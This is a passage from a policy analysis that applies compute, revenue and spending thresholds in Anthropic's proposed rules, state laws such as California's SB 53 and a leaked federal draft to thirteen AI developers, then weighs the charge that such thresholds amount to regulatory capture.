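| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 (Epoch AI, June 2025) | Hundreds of billions a year (Alphabet's accounts) | No separate figure |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2 × 10^25, unfinished (Epoch AI, June 2025) | More than $160 billion (2024) | Billions, no exact figure |
| xAI | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 (Epoch AI, 2026) | Billions a year with SpaceX | No separate figure |
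| Microsoft | None listed above 10^25 (Epoch AI, June 2025) | Hundreds of billions a year (company accounts) | No separate figure |
| Amazon | None listed above 10^25 (Epoch AI, June 2025) | Hundreds of billions a year (company accounts) | No separate figure |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 (Epoch AI, June 2025) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Moonshot | None listed above 10^25 (Epoch AI, June 2025) | About $1 billion annualized (张, September 2026) | Unknown |
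| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10^24 (calculated from its 2024 report) | $500 million (China Money Network) or about $1 billion (张), annualized, both September 2026 | Unknown |
| Alibaba | Qwen-2.5 72B, 7.9 × 10^24 (Epoch AI, June 2025) | $2.4 billion annualized from models (张, September 2026); whole group far more | Part of the $31 billion shared with Tencent and Baidu (Rhodium Group, first half of 2026) |
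| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Little or none | Unknown |
| Ai2 | None listed above 10^25 (Epoch AI, June 2025) | Mostly grants and gifts | Unknown |

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped start the laboratory Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The laboratory planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a Seattle nonprofit that publishes its models along with their training data and code.

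### Applying the three rules

The next table applies each rule to these figures. Anthropic's July 2025 examples had no compute threshold, so "passes" in that column means only that the developer meets the threshold of about $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. The state-law column refers to the heavier tier, for developers above both 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint builds on those laws and has no numerical thresholds of its own. Each unknown cell lists the missing figure needed to settle it.

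| Developer | Anthropic's July 2025 examples | Anthropic's June 2026 rule | State laws, heavier tier | Legal reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Passes | Covered | Almost certainly covered | American company |
| OpenAI | Passes | Covered | Very probably covered; compute of its newest models would confirm it | American company |
| Google | Passes | Covered | Very probably covered; compute of its newest models would confirm it | American company |
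| Meta | Passes | Covered | Unknown: compute of Muse Spark and its successors | American company |
| xAI | Passes | Covered | Covered | American company |
| Microsoft | Passes | Unknown: compute of its own largest model | Unknown: same figure | American company |
| Amazon | Passes | Unknown: compute of its own largest model | Unknown: same figure | American company |
| Mistral | Unknown: revenue and spending | Unknown: AI revenue and research spending | Unknown: compute of its newest model, and revenue | French; probably reachable through American sales |
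| Moonshot | Passes | Unknown: compute, and AI revenue over a full year | Unknown: compute, and 2025 revenue | Chinese; easier to reach if it earns money from American cloud platforms |
| DeepSeek | Passes | Unknown: compute, and either AI revenue or research spending | Unknown: compute, and 2025 revenue | Chinese; doubtful if it only posts weights |
| Alibaba | Passes | Unknown: compute | Unknown: compute | Chinese, but its shares trade in New York |
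| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown: spending | Unknown: compute and research spending | Not covered without revenue; lighter tier depends on compute | American and Israeli company |
| Ai2 | Unknown: size of its grants, and whether they count as revenue | Very probably not covered | Very probably not covered | American nonprofit |

Anthropic's 2026 rule clearly covers five of the thirteen firms. The estimates in the first table put only two, xAI and Anthropic, above the states' 10^26 cutoff, and the Anthropic estimate is speculative. Part of this gap reflects outsiders' limited information, since developers know how much compute they used and can tell whether the state laws cover them even when nobody else can.

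A company can meet every numerical test and still be hard to regulate. Anthropic's scope provisions don't mention foreign developers. DeepSeek plans to list its shares in Shanghai, according to China Money Network, so American regulators would have less leverage over it than over Alibaba. 张 notes that Moonshot has been seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from offering its Kimi K3 model. Such a deal would create a stream of payments that American authorities could act on.

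### Between the two compute cutoffs

Meta is the clearest example of how the choice of cutoff can change which firms are covered. Anthropic's rule covers Meta because of Llama 3.1 405B and the company's AI spending. The state laws might not, since Meta's largest training run in the first table used about half their threshold of 10^26 operations.

ByteDance, though not in the table, is in a similar position. Epoch AI estimates that ByteDance's Doubao-pro model took 2.5 × 10^25 operations to train, and labels that estimate high-precision. ByteDance's AI business had annualized revenue of about $4 billion in July 2026, eight times Anthropic's threshold. The company would need a training run four times as large as Doubao-pro's to pass the state cutoff. It may well have done one since, because training runs that grow at the frontier's pace quadruple in size in about ten months.

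There is less doubt that OpenAI is covered. GPT-4.5, its largest model with a numerical compute estimate, is at about two-thirds of the state cutoff of 10^26 operations. Transformer reports that GPT-5, the next main release, used less pre-training compute than its predecessor. If OpenAI had kept making each generation about a hundred times larger, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations. A company can therefore improve its best model while its largest pre-training run shrinks. But California also counts reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has released several generations since GPT-5, so it would be surprising if none had crossed the cutoff.

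Google probably crossed the threshold in late 2025. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum post, estimates that Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each took 10 to 25 times as much compute as the original GPT-4. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would place each newer model between 2 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The post bases its estimate on the hardware available to the companies, not on anything they disclosed.

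Mistral is close to the lower cutoff. Mistral Large 2 is estimated at 2.1 × 10^25, but the estimate is labeled low-precision. If the true figure were smaller by a factor of 2.2, the average error in Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates, the model would fall just below 10^25. A newer model has probably put Mistral above the cutoff anyway. In that case, whether Anthropic's rule covers Mistral would depend on whether it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on research.

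### Annualized revenue is not a year's revenue

A fast-growing company can be above a revenue threshold on the annualized figures reported in the press but below it under a law that counts a year's actual revenue. Zhipu, a Chinese developer that now calls itself Z.ai, is the extreme case. Its annualized recurring revenue rose from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August, more than three times Anthropic's threshold, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), another Chinese news report on Rhodium's research.

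That is growth from about $6 million to about $133 million a month. If revenue grew by the same percentage every month, Zhipu took in about $360 million over those eight months, below the $500 million threshold. At August's monthly rate, it would pass the threshold for the calendar year around the end of September. So in the summer of 2026, whether Anthropic's rule covered Zhipu depended on the meaning of "annual", which the framework doesn't define. Zhipu's compute is less in doubt, since Epoch AI puts two of its models above 10^25.

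California's test would use 2025 revenue instead. According to 张, 73.7% of Zhipu's revenue that year came from installing models on individual customers' own systems. If the remaining 26.3% was no more than January's annualized $74 million, Zhipu's total revenue for 2025 was at most about $280 million. Zhipu would then stay out of the heavier tier throughout 2026, even with a model above 10^26, and probably enter it in January 2027.

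Moonshot may be in the same position. Its annualized revenue of $1 billion is twice the threshold, but investors valued it at about $4 billion at the end of 2025 and $50 billion in August 2026, which suggests that most of its revenue is recent. To apply Anthropic's rule, a regulator would need Moonshot's revenue over twelve months and the number of active parameters and training tokens for Kimi K3.

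### DeepSeek's revenue and its open weights

Rhodium's figure for DeepSeek's revenue is $500 million, the same as Anthropic's revenue threshold. A developer has to earn more than that to pass the threshold, so DeepSeek would not pass on this figure, which is probably rounded. China Money Network gives DeepSeek's valuation as $74 billion and also as 163 times its annualized revenue. If both refer to the same valuation, the revenue is about $454 million. Epoch AI's estimate of about $1 billion is well above the threshold.

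DeepSeek earns little relative to how much people use its models, because it publishes the weights and other companies sell access to them. 张 reports Epoch AI's estimate that about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. If all of its revenue came from selling access, customers would be spending between $6 billion and $12.5 billion a year on its models in total.

In August 2026, Zhipu released the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash while also selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose among hosts. Within 20 days, 26 competitors were offering the same model. Zhipu's share of the traffic fell from 88% to 22%, even though total use of the model grew by 17%.

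Revenue tests therefore treat open developers more lightly, even when the law doesn't mention open weights. Two developers with equally capable and popular models could be on opposite sides of a $500 million revenue threshold because one let others sell its model. The spending alternative in Anthropic's rule reduces this effect, and DeepSeek will probably meet it first. If DeepSeek spent a quarter of its new $12 billion on research over two years, it would spend $1.5 billion a year.

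Whether DeepSeek is covered would then depend on compute. To pass 10^25, it needs a training run about three times as large as V3's, which would cost about $16 million at its own prices. 张 also reports that over 70% of DeepSeek's computing power goes to training rather than to serving users, so it should easily be able to do a run of that size. It is harder to infer from these numbers that it could do a run above 10^26, about thirty times the size of V3's.

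### Large companies that only compute could exclude

Alibaba's model services alone earn almost five times Anthropic's revenue threshold, and the group's total revenue is far above the states' figure. For a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba used for Qwen3, the formula for training compute gives the number of active parameters needed to reach 10^25:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 36 trillion) ≈ 46 billion

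Reaching 10^26 would take 460 billion active parameters, which would be very large for a mixture-of-experts model, whereas many developers could train a model with 46 billion. Anthropic's cutoff is therefore more likely to cover Alibaba than the states' cutoff is, though a single technical disclosure could show whether Alibaba meets either one.

Microsoft and Amazon also pass every revenue test. Neither appears on Epoch AI's list of developers with models above 10^25, but this is stronger evidence that Microsoft had no such model than that Amazon had none. Epoch AI exhaustively reviewed recent releases from Microsoft and six other companies that it knew had enough hardware for large-scale training, but not from Amazon. The search is also a year and a half old. If Microsoft's own models were all still below 10^25, the company could earn billions selling OpenAI's models and remain outside Anthropic's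 rule, because it would have developed nothing that the rule covers.

xAI almost certainly passes the spending test in Anthropic's rule, so it hardly matters how the rule would treat its revenue. At the price derived from DeepSeek's figures, Grok 4's training run alone would cost about $800 million, not counting salaries, experiments or failed runs. Clawdbytes (2026), a site that summarized an Epoch AI newsletter, reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. California would count that rent along with SpaceX's other revenue, but it is unclear whether rent from an AI developer for chips is "AI-derived" revenue under Anthropic's rule.

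### Developers with little or no revenue

Safe Superintelligence can't reach California's heavier tier without revenue, however large its models are. Anthropic's rule could cover it, but only if it spends more than $1 billion a year on research and has a model above 10^25. A private company with no product has little reason to publish either number. California's lighter tier wouldn't necessarily reveal them, since it requires transparency reports only when a developer releases a new frontier model.

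Ai2 has probably not trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's search included the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, and Ai2 publishes enough about its models for outsiders to calculate their compute, so the search would probably have found one. A 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $160 million, a very large sum for a nonprofit research institute.

Ai2's nonprofit status doesn't exempt it from any of the three rules, and New York's exemption for academic research applies only to accredited colleges. If Ai2 trained a large enough model, California would have to decide whether gifts and grants count as "gross revenues". Anthropic's narrower term would probably exclude donations, but a government grant to build an AI model is harder to classify.

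### Two invented developers

Suppose a startup has trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, earns $40 million a year and spends $600 million on AI research. Its model used five times the compute of Anthropic's cutoff, but the startup has only 8% of the required revenue and 60% of the required research spending, so it has no duties under Anthropic's 2026 rule. It also falls short of both the revenue and spending examples from 2025. In California, it isn't a frontier developer because its model used half the cutoff compute, so it doesn't have even the lighter duties.

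That could change within half a year. If the firm's spending grew 3.5-fold a year, in line with the cost of frontier training, it would pass $1 billion after about five months. If its training compute grew fivefold a year, it would pass 10^26 at about the same time. Under Anthropic's rule, the firm would then go from having no duties to having all of them, including outside evaluation and a risk report every six months. In California, it would be in the lighter tier until its revenue had grown more than twelvefold.

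A more recent federal discussion draft, 37 pages long and last edited on September 29, 2026, might cover the startup immediately. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it defines a frontier developer by the 10^25 cutoff alone, which would include the startup. The draft also has a higher tier with heavier duties, which wouldn't necessarily apply to the startup. A Politico Pro report, relayed in a LinkedIn post, linked the draft to Anthropic, but the draft never names the company, and Rijo couldn't confirm who wrote it.

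The second developer is a laboratory with no revenue that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic's 2026 rule covers it fully, since its training compute is twenty times the cutoff and its spending is 50% above the threshold. Its spending also meets the example threshold from 2025. SB 53 puts it only in the lighter tier, because neither it nor any affiliate has revenue.

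The laboratory might not stay covered by Anthropic's rule, because buying $700 million of chips and writing them off over five years would reduce its research expenses for the year to $940 million. It would need more than $500 million of revenue in a calendar year to reach California's heavier tier, but only $50 million over three years to reach the FRONTIER Act's large tier, because it already meets that bill's spending test.

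Both hypothetical developers are plausible. A startup could spend $600 million a year after one large funding round, and a laboratory could operate without revenue if its investors were willing to wait. The laboratory's model uses four times as much training compute as the startup's, but California treats the laboratory more lightly only because it has sold nothing.

### How far above the lines the authors stood

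Anthropic was far above the thresholds it gave as examples in 2025. Its annualized revenue had reached $5 billion by July of that year, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*. That was 50 times the $100 million example, and still ten times the figure after California raised it to $500 million. Epoch AI also cites projections for 2025 of $4.5 billion in revenue and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. These imply about $9.7 billion in costs, nearly ten times the spending example, though some of that paid for serving customers.

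By June 2026, Anthropic exceeded the revenue threshold by a wider margin. Epoch AI put its annualized revenue in the tens of billions of dollars in May, at least 40 times the new $500 million threshold, and by September it was 130 times the threshold. Counting only revenue from AI did not bring Anthropic below the threshold, because selling AI is its business. Anthropic would still be covered if the revenue test were removed. Even if only a tenth of its third-quarter computing bill was for research, that spending would run at about $4 billion a year, four times the spending threshold.

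Compute is the only test Anthropic could plausibly fail, and failing it would exempt the company, because a developer must pass that test to be covered. Claude Opus 4 is at about 15 times the 10^25 cutoff. Outsiders would have been less certain that a 10^26 cutoff covered Anthropic, because Epoch AI's range for that model runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Anthropic's choice of the lower cutoff therefore made its own coverage harder to dispute. The forum estimate for Opus 4.5 is above both cutoffs. A 10^27 cutoff would exceed the estimates for both Claude models and for Grok 4, but Anthropic's newest models may have used more compute than that.

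OpenAI's margin is harder to calculate because its blueprint has no thresholds, but OpenAI was far above the revenue threshold in the state laws it wants Congress to build on. Its annualized revenue was $5 billion at the start of 2025 and reached $13 billion that August, so its total 2025 revenue, which California counts in 2026, was probably at least ten times the $500 million threshold.

A higher compute cutoff might have exempted OpenAI. Epoch AI's June 2025 list has no numerical estimate above 10^26 for an OpenAI model, and without the company's own totals, outsiders can't be sure whether a cutoff of, say, 3 × 10^26 would have exempted it in June 2026. But OpenAI also asked for mandatory federal evaluations of "the most capable frontier models", and any plausible definition of that phrase would have included OpenAI's own.

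## Whether the thresholds favour the companies that propose them

Anthropic and OpenAI are both far above the thresholds they have proposed or endorsed, so the thresholds would not exempt them. Critics usually accuse them of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public end up protecting the companies they regulate. They direct this accusation mostly at Anthropic, which has proposed exact thresholds and lobbied for them.

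Suppose a leading AI company already spends $30 million a year on risk reports, outside evaluators and security. A law requiring all three might add $1 million a year for lawyers and filings. A rival that does none of this would have to spend $31 million a year once it crossed the threshold. Supporting the law would make the leader look responsible, and the law would add far more to its rival's costs than to its own. Economists call this tactic "raising rivals' costs".

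Anthropic's statements support part of this argument. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having adopted similar approaches. But the pattern extends beyond bills that Anthropic supports. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that modest state bills mirroring industry practice had become law while the most demanding ones had failed. Any frontier law that can pass may therefore require little change from the leading companies.

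An incumbent might also profit directly from the rules. In October 2026 the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) argued that latecomers to frontier AI would face an absurdly high cost of entry, because a company that crossed the threshold would need a safety team, outside evaluations and a reporting system all at once. Its article *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026) adds that Anthropic's existing evaluations and reports could go straight into government tender documents, so its reputation for safety would help it win contracts.

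Anthropic's defenders can answer that a company trying to keep startups out would ask for a low threshold or none at all. The revenue threshold Anthropic proposed in June 2026 is five times the example it gave in 2025. Under the rule it proposed, a developer has no duties until it passes the revenue or spending test. Until then, it pays nothing for compliance while competing against companies that have to pay.

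There is also an innocent reason to put existing practice into law. A company that publishes risk reports voluntarily can stop when a competitor gets ahead by skipping them. A legal duty prevents that, so it is worth having even if it changes nothing at first.

This answers the charge for ten-person startups, but a leading company has more reason to fear a laboratory with $600 million in AI revenue and a model close to the frontier, which Anthropic's rule would cover. Whether the charge holds therefore depends on how much compliance would cost a company that has just crossed the threshold.

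### What a fixed cost does to different firms

A revenue threshold limits the share of revenue that a covered company can lose to a fixed cost. If compliance costs *F* a year and a rule covers only companies with revenue above *R*, no covered company pays more than *F* ÷ *R* of its revenue. The table shows the effect with two assumed costs, neither of which is an estimate for a particular law. The lower, $3 million, would pay six specialists $500,000 each to write documents and file reports. The higher, $30 million, would also pay for outside evaluators and extra security.

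| Developer | Yearly revenue or spending | Share taken by $3 million | Share taken by $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup far below the financial thresholds | $40 million in revenue | 7.5% | 75% |
| Company just above Anthropic's revenue threshold | $500 million in revenue | 0.6% | 6% |
| Laboratory with no sales, just above the spending threshold | $1 billion in research spending | 0.3% | 3% |
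| Anthropic | $65 billion in revenue (annualized, September 2026) | 0.005% | 0.05% |

Whatever the fixed cost is, it takes up 130 times as large a share of revenue at a company just above the revenue threshold as at Anthropic, which supports the critics. But a cost of 6% of revenue is unlikely to stop a company that can afford frontier training, since the computing for a single run of 10^26 operations costs about $160 million at the price derived from DeepSeek's figures. Computing is a much bigger barrier to entry than either assumed cost.

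The first row shows why the financial test matters. A startup with $40 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would be exempt under Anthropic's June rule but would have duties under the EU's stricter tier, which has no financial test. If those duties cost $30 million a year, they would take most of the startup's revenue.

Compliance costs aren't entirely fixed. A leading company releases more models and uses them more widely internally, so it has more to evaluate and report. A law that required a separate evaluation for each model would narrow the gap between large and small developers.

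Delays would favour a company with several successful products, which could keep selling them while an evaluator examines its new model. A laboratory whose first product is waiting for approval has nothing to sell, and if it spends $1 billion a year, each month of waiting uses up about $83 million. Delays could matter more than the cost of evaluators and filings, especially under Anthropic's proposal, which would let the government block a release.

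### The leaked draft and Sacks's criticism

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as the White House's AI czar, has made the charge of regulatory capture for more than a year. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state regulation that he said was damaging startups (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Amodei rebutted the claims, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

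The argument resumed in August 2026, when Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but an industry can thrive with very few companies, so the reply doesn't settle whether regulation would keep new ones out.

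On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which gave both sides actual legislative text to argue about. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, confirmed that the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he described it as a translation of the June framework into legislative language.

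Sacks attacked the draft's 10^25 cutoff the next day. In a post carried by 24/7 Wall St., he said some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the cutoff on November 30, the day Amodei published an essay with five principles for AI legislation (Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He said 10^25 was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he also expected better-funded laboratories to absorb the costs more easily than smaller firms and independent developers.

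#### Whether the draft keeps the financial tests

Sacks's criticism depends on whether a company must meet a financial test as well as exceed the 10^25 compute threshold. The June framework requires both, and 虎嗅网 relied on that rule when it counted only five companies large enough for the draft to cover. If the draft required both throughout, Sacks would be wrong about nearly every startup.

According to Rijo's account, the lower of the draft's two tiers has no financial test. Public accounts don't make clear whether the higher tier keeps the $500 million and $1 billion tests. Anthropic says it meant the draft to match its framework, which is a reason to expect that the higher tier keeps them, but the lower tier already departs from the framework by covering companies of any size.

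If the higher tier keeps the financial tests, the dispute is mainly about the lower tier's duties for small developers. Those duties wouldn't be much of a barrier if they resemble California's lighter ones. Sacks has a much stronger case if the higher tier also lacks a financial test, or if the lower tier includes costly evaluations. A startup with very little revenue could then face large costs, which the June framework would have prevented.

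#### How far 10^25 would reach

Sacks's factor of 100 is plausible but somewhat higher than public estimates support. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in 2026, Grok 4's, used about 50 times as much compute as the cutoff, and newer models may have used more. A model at 10^25 also isn't necessarily harmless just because frontier models use far more compute. DeepSeek's R1 reached the frontier of early 2025 with less than 10^25.

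"Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration if the draft counts only a developer's own training, because most startups build products on other companies' models instead of training their own. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 worldwide by the end of 2028. Even if each came from a different developer, 165 companies would be a small fraction of the AI industry. Epoch AI's June 2025 list had 33 such models from 12 developers, and at that ratio 165 models would come from about 60 developers.

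Sacks's prediction would be much more accurate if a court read the rule as counting the compute used to train an open model toward the total of any startup that fine-tunes it. Adding a sentence that limits the count to compute the developer itself used would rule out that reading.

Even without that reading, his use of "eventually" is partly justified. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, a 10^25 run that costs about $16 million today will cost about $2.2 million in five years. A company paying $3 million a year for compliance would then spend more on compliance than on training the model. This is a good argument for reviewing the cutoff regularly or pairing it with a financial test, but a weaker one for rejecting the bill.

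Sacks's complaint would soon apply to California's cutoff of 10^26 too. If leading models are at 10^27 now and keep growing at the usual pace, they will reach 100 times the cutoff in about 17 months.

#### Anthropic's answer

Most other critics thought the draft was too weak. It would let the Commerce Department block a model only by persuading a federal court, bar other agencies from suspending one, and override several kinds of state AI law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft the work of a company trying to protect itself from an unpredictable administration that had targeted it. This is also a charge of self-interest, but the perceived threat is the government rather than startups.

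Cimino answered these critics but not Sacks. He grouped their objections under preemption, model blocking, risk thresholds and updates. By risk thresholds he meant the amount of harm that would justify blocking a model, an amount Anthropic had taken from California law. None of the four headings concerned which developers the draft would cover. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption wording.

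Amodei replied at greater length in December, in a post to a critic who also wants strong regulation. He wrote that he had read public-choice economics, the study of how interest groups shape government, to judge whether claims of regulatory capture were sound. He concluded that capture does happen in some industries but that the way critics apply the idea to AI makes almost no sense. He also conceded that Anthropic isn't free of bias, according to the full Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026).

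He admitted that the company shouldn't have presented the draft in a form that looked like a complete bill, and that the draft's preemption language was too broad. He said he hadn't read the text because it wasn't a serious attempt to get a bill passed. He didn't mention the 10^25 cutoff. So Anthropic has answered the general charge of capture, but neither Cimino nor Amodei addressed Sacks's objection to the cutoff.

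#### Sacks's own interests

Sacks has financial interests too. He co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, and startup investors gain when regulation costs their companies less. Gizmodo reported in 2025 that he and the firm claimed to have sold large parts of their AI and crypto investments. In July 2025, while he was advising the White House, Craft funded a $22 million round for Vultron, which makes AI tools for federal contractors. Vultron mentioned his government role in its announcement.

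That investment wouldn't gain much from a higher compute cutoff, because a company that makes tools for contractors is unlikely to need a training run of 10^25 operations. Sacks has a broader stake in the coverage rule, because his business does better if startups can grow without meeting new duties. His holdings in late 2026 could strengthen or weaken that motive, but the 2025 reports can't show what they were. His holdings don't affect whether his arithmetic about the cutoff is correct.

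In September 2026 Sacks said he would rather keep AI developers in check through product liability than through an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability usually has no compute or revenue threshold, so an injured customer can sue a two-person startup as easily as Google. Apart from insurance, a startup that harms nobody would pay less than under a law with reporting duties, but one that did serious harm might go bankrupt, and its victims might recover very little.

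### The Massachusetts evaluation bill

Anthropic's support for rules that its largest rivals dislike is some evidence about its motives. In 2026 the Massachusetts Senate considered a proposal that would require big AI developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information reports that Anthropic was at odds with Google and OpenAI over the proposal. In his December post, Amodei listed Massachusetts among five states where Anthropic had been able to push for bills stronger than SB 53.

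Three evaluations a year would be three times as many as Illinois requires. Anthropic's June framework would require a risk report only every six months, so the company supported a more frequent duty than it had proposed. If each evaluation cost $2 million, the yearly total of $6 million would be about 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue and 1.2% of the revenue of a company just above $500 million.

If the simplest version of the capture argument were right, Google and OpenAI should have welcomed the rule. Google has far more revenue than Anthropic and could afford the evaluators' fees even more easily. Its opposition suggests that it didn't expect the rule to protect it from new competitors, or expected the protection to be worth less than the trouble. It may have cared less about the fees than about delays or giving outsiders access to its models.

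Anthropic could still have other self-interested motives. If it already worked closely with outside evaluators and its large rivals didn't, frequent evaluations would disrupt those rivals more than Anthropic. Anthropic would also gain from a law that made customers consider safety. Neither motive has much to do with startups, unless the bill covers them.

The bill's coverage clause is therefore better evidence on the charge of regulatory capture than Anthropic's support alone. If "big AI developers" means companies that exceed both 10^26 operations in training compute and $500 million in annual revenue, as in the heavier tier of other state laws, the cost falls almost entirely on Anthropic and companies that can easily pay. If the clause used only a compute cutoff, three evaluations a year could consume 15% of the revenue of a startup earning $40 million. Anthropic's support for that version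 would fit Sacks's account much better.

### Telling self-interest from conviction

Much of Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with either wanting to protect the public or wanting an advantage that rivals can't easily overcome. A company with the first motive would support SB 53, exempt small firms and place itself above the threshold, but so would a company with the second motive if it knew that legislators wouldn't pass a bill that burdened startups. A history of supporting laws that match its own practices is also weak evidence of motive, because a company may adopt those practices out of conviction and then benefit when its rivals have to copy them.

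Anthropic's position on SB 1047 in 2024 is more informative, because the company was much smaller then. Amodei says it had about 500 employees and wasn't yet one of the large AI companies. A fixed compliance cost would have been a bigger burden for Anthropic than for Google, so raising rivals' costs was a poor reason to support the bill. He says he spent many hours a day on the bill for several weeks, and that one investor made extreme threats to get Anthropic to oppose it outright. Anthropic first sought amendments and then gave the bill only cautious support, which also fits a company trying to limit its own burden, though simply opposing the bill would have been easier.

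Amodei's account of SB 53 also gives some reason to doubt that Anthropic chose a weak law for its own convenience. He says the company prepared a stronger draft, which became one source for SB 53, and that the bill's sponsors then had to compromise to keep at least one other large AI company neutral. He doesn't say whether raising the revenue threshold to $500 million was one of those compromises. Amodei is an interested party, but lawmakers and other companies could contradict his account if it were wrong.

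Private documents are useful because companies have less reason to write them for show. Amodei says Anthropic advocates the same things in private and in public. But he admits that the private draft had broader preemption than the company intended, and broad preemption would benefit a company that operates in many states. Carelessness could explain the difference. If the draft's lower tier also covers startups that the public framework exempts, Anthropic would have a second difference to explain, and it would bear directly on the charge of regulatory capture.

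Future bills could provide clearer tests of whether a company supports a threshold for safety or to limit competition. Congress could pay for a company's evaluations in its first two years above the threshold. This would preserve the safety benefit and remove much of the cost to new competitors. A company motivated by safety should have no objection, so opposition would suggest that it wanted to limit competition. Congress could also add the June framework's financial test to the draft's lower tier. If Anthropic opposed this, it would need to show that small developers with models just above 10^25 posed enough risk to justify covering them.

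Another test is whether Anthropic keeps supporting rules that burden the leaders themselves. Amodei says it will back mandatory waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement. Such a rule would burden the most advanced laboratories most, and exempt followers could use the time to catch up, so it would be a poor way to keep startups out. Anthropic's support is less clear evidence that it is acting unselfishly toward other leaders, because a company that is ahead might be glad to see its closest rivals wait too.

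Few people outside Anthropic have taken up Amodei's proposals so far, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that they have had a chilly reception. If Anthropic lobbied hard for a waiting period that had a real chance of passing, that would be better evidence of its motives than endorsing one in an essay. Anthropic could also publish the model evaluations behind its choice of 10^25. If they showed serious dangers just above that level, they would justify the cutoff even if Anthropic stood to gain from it.
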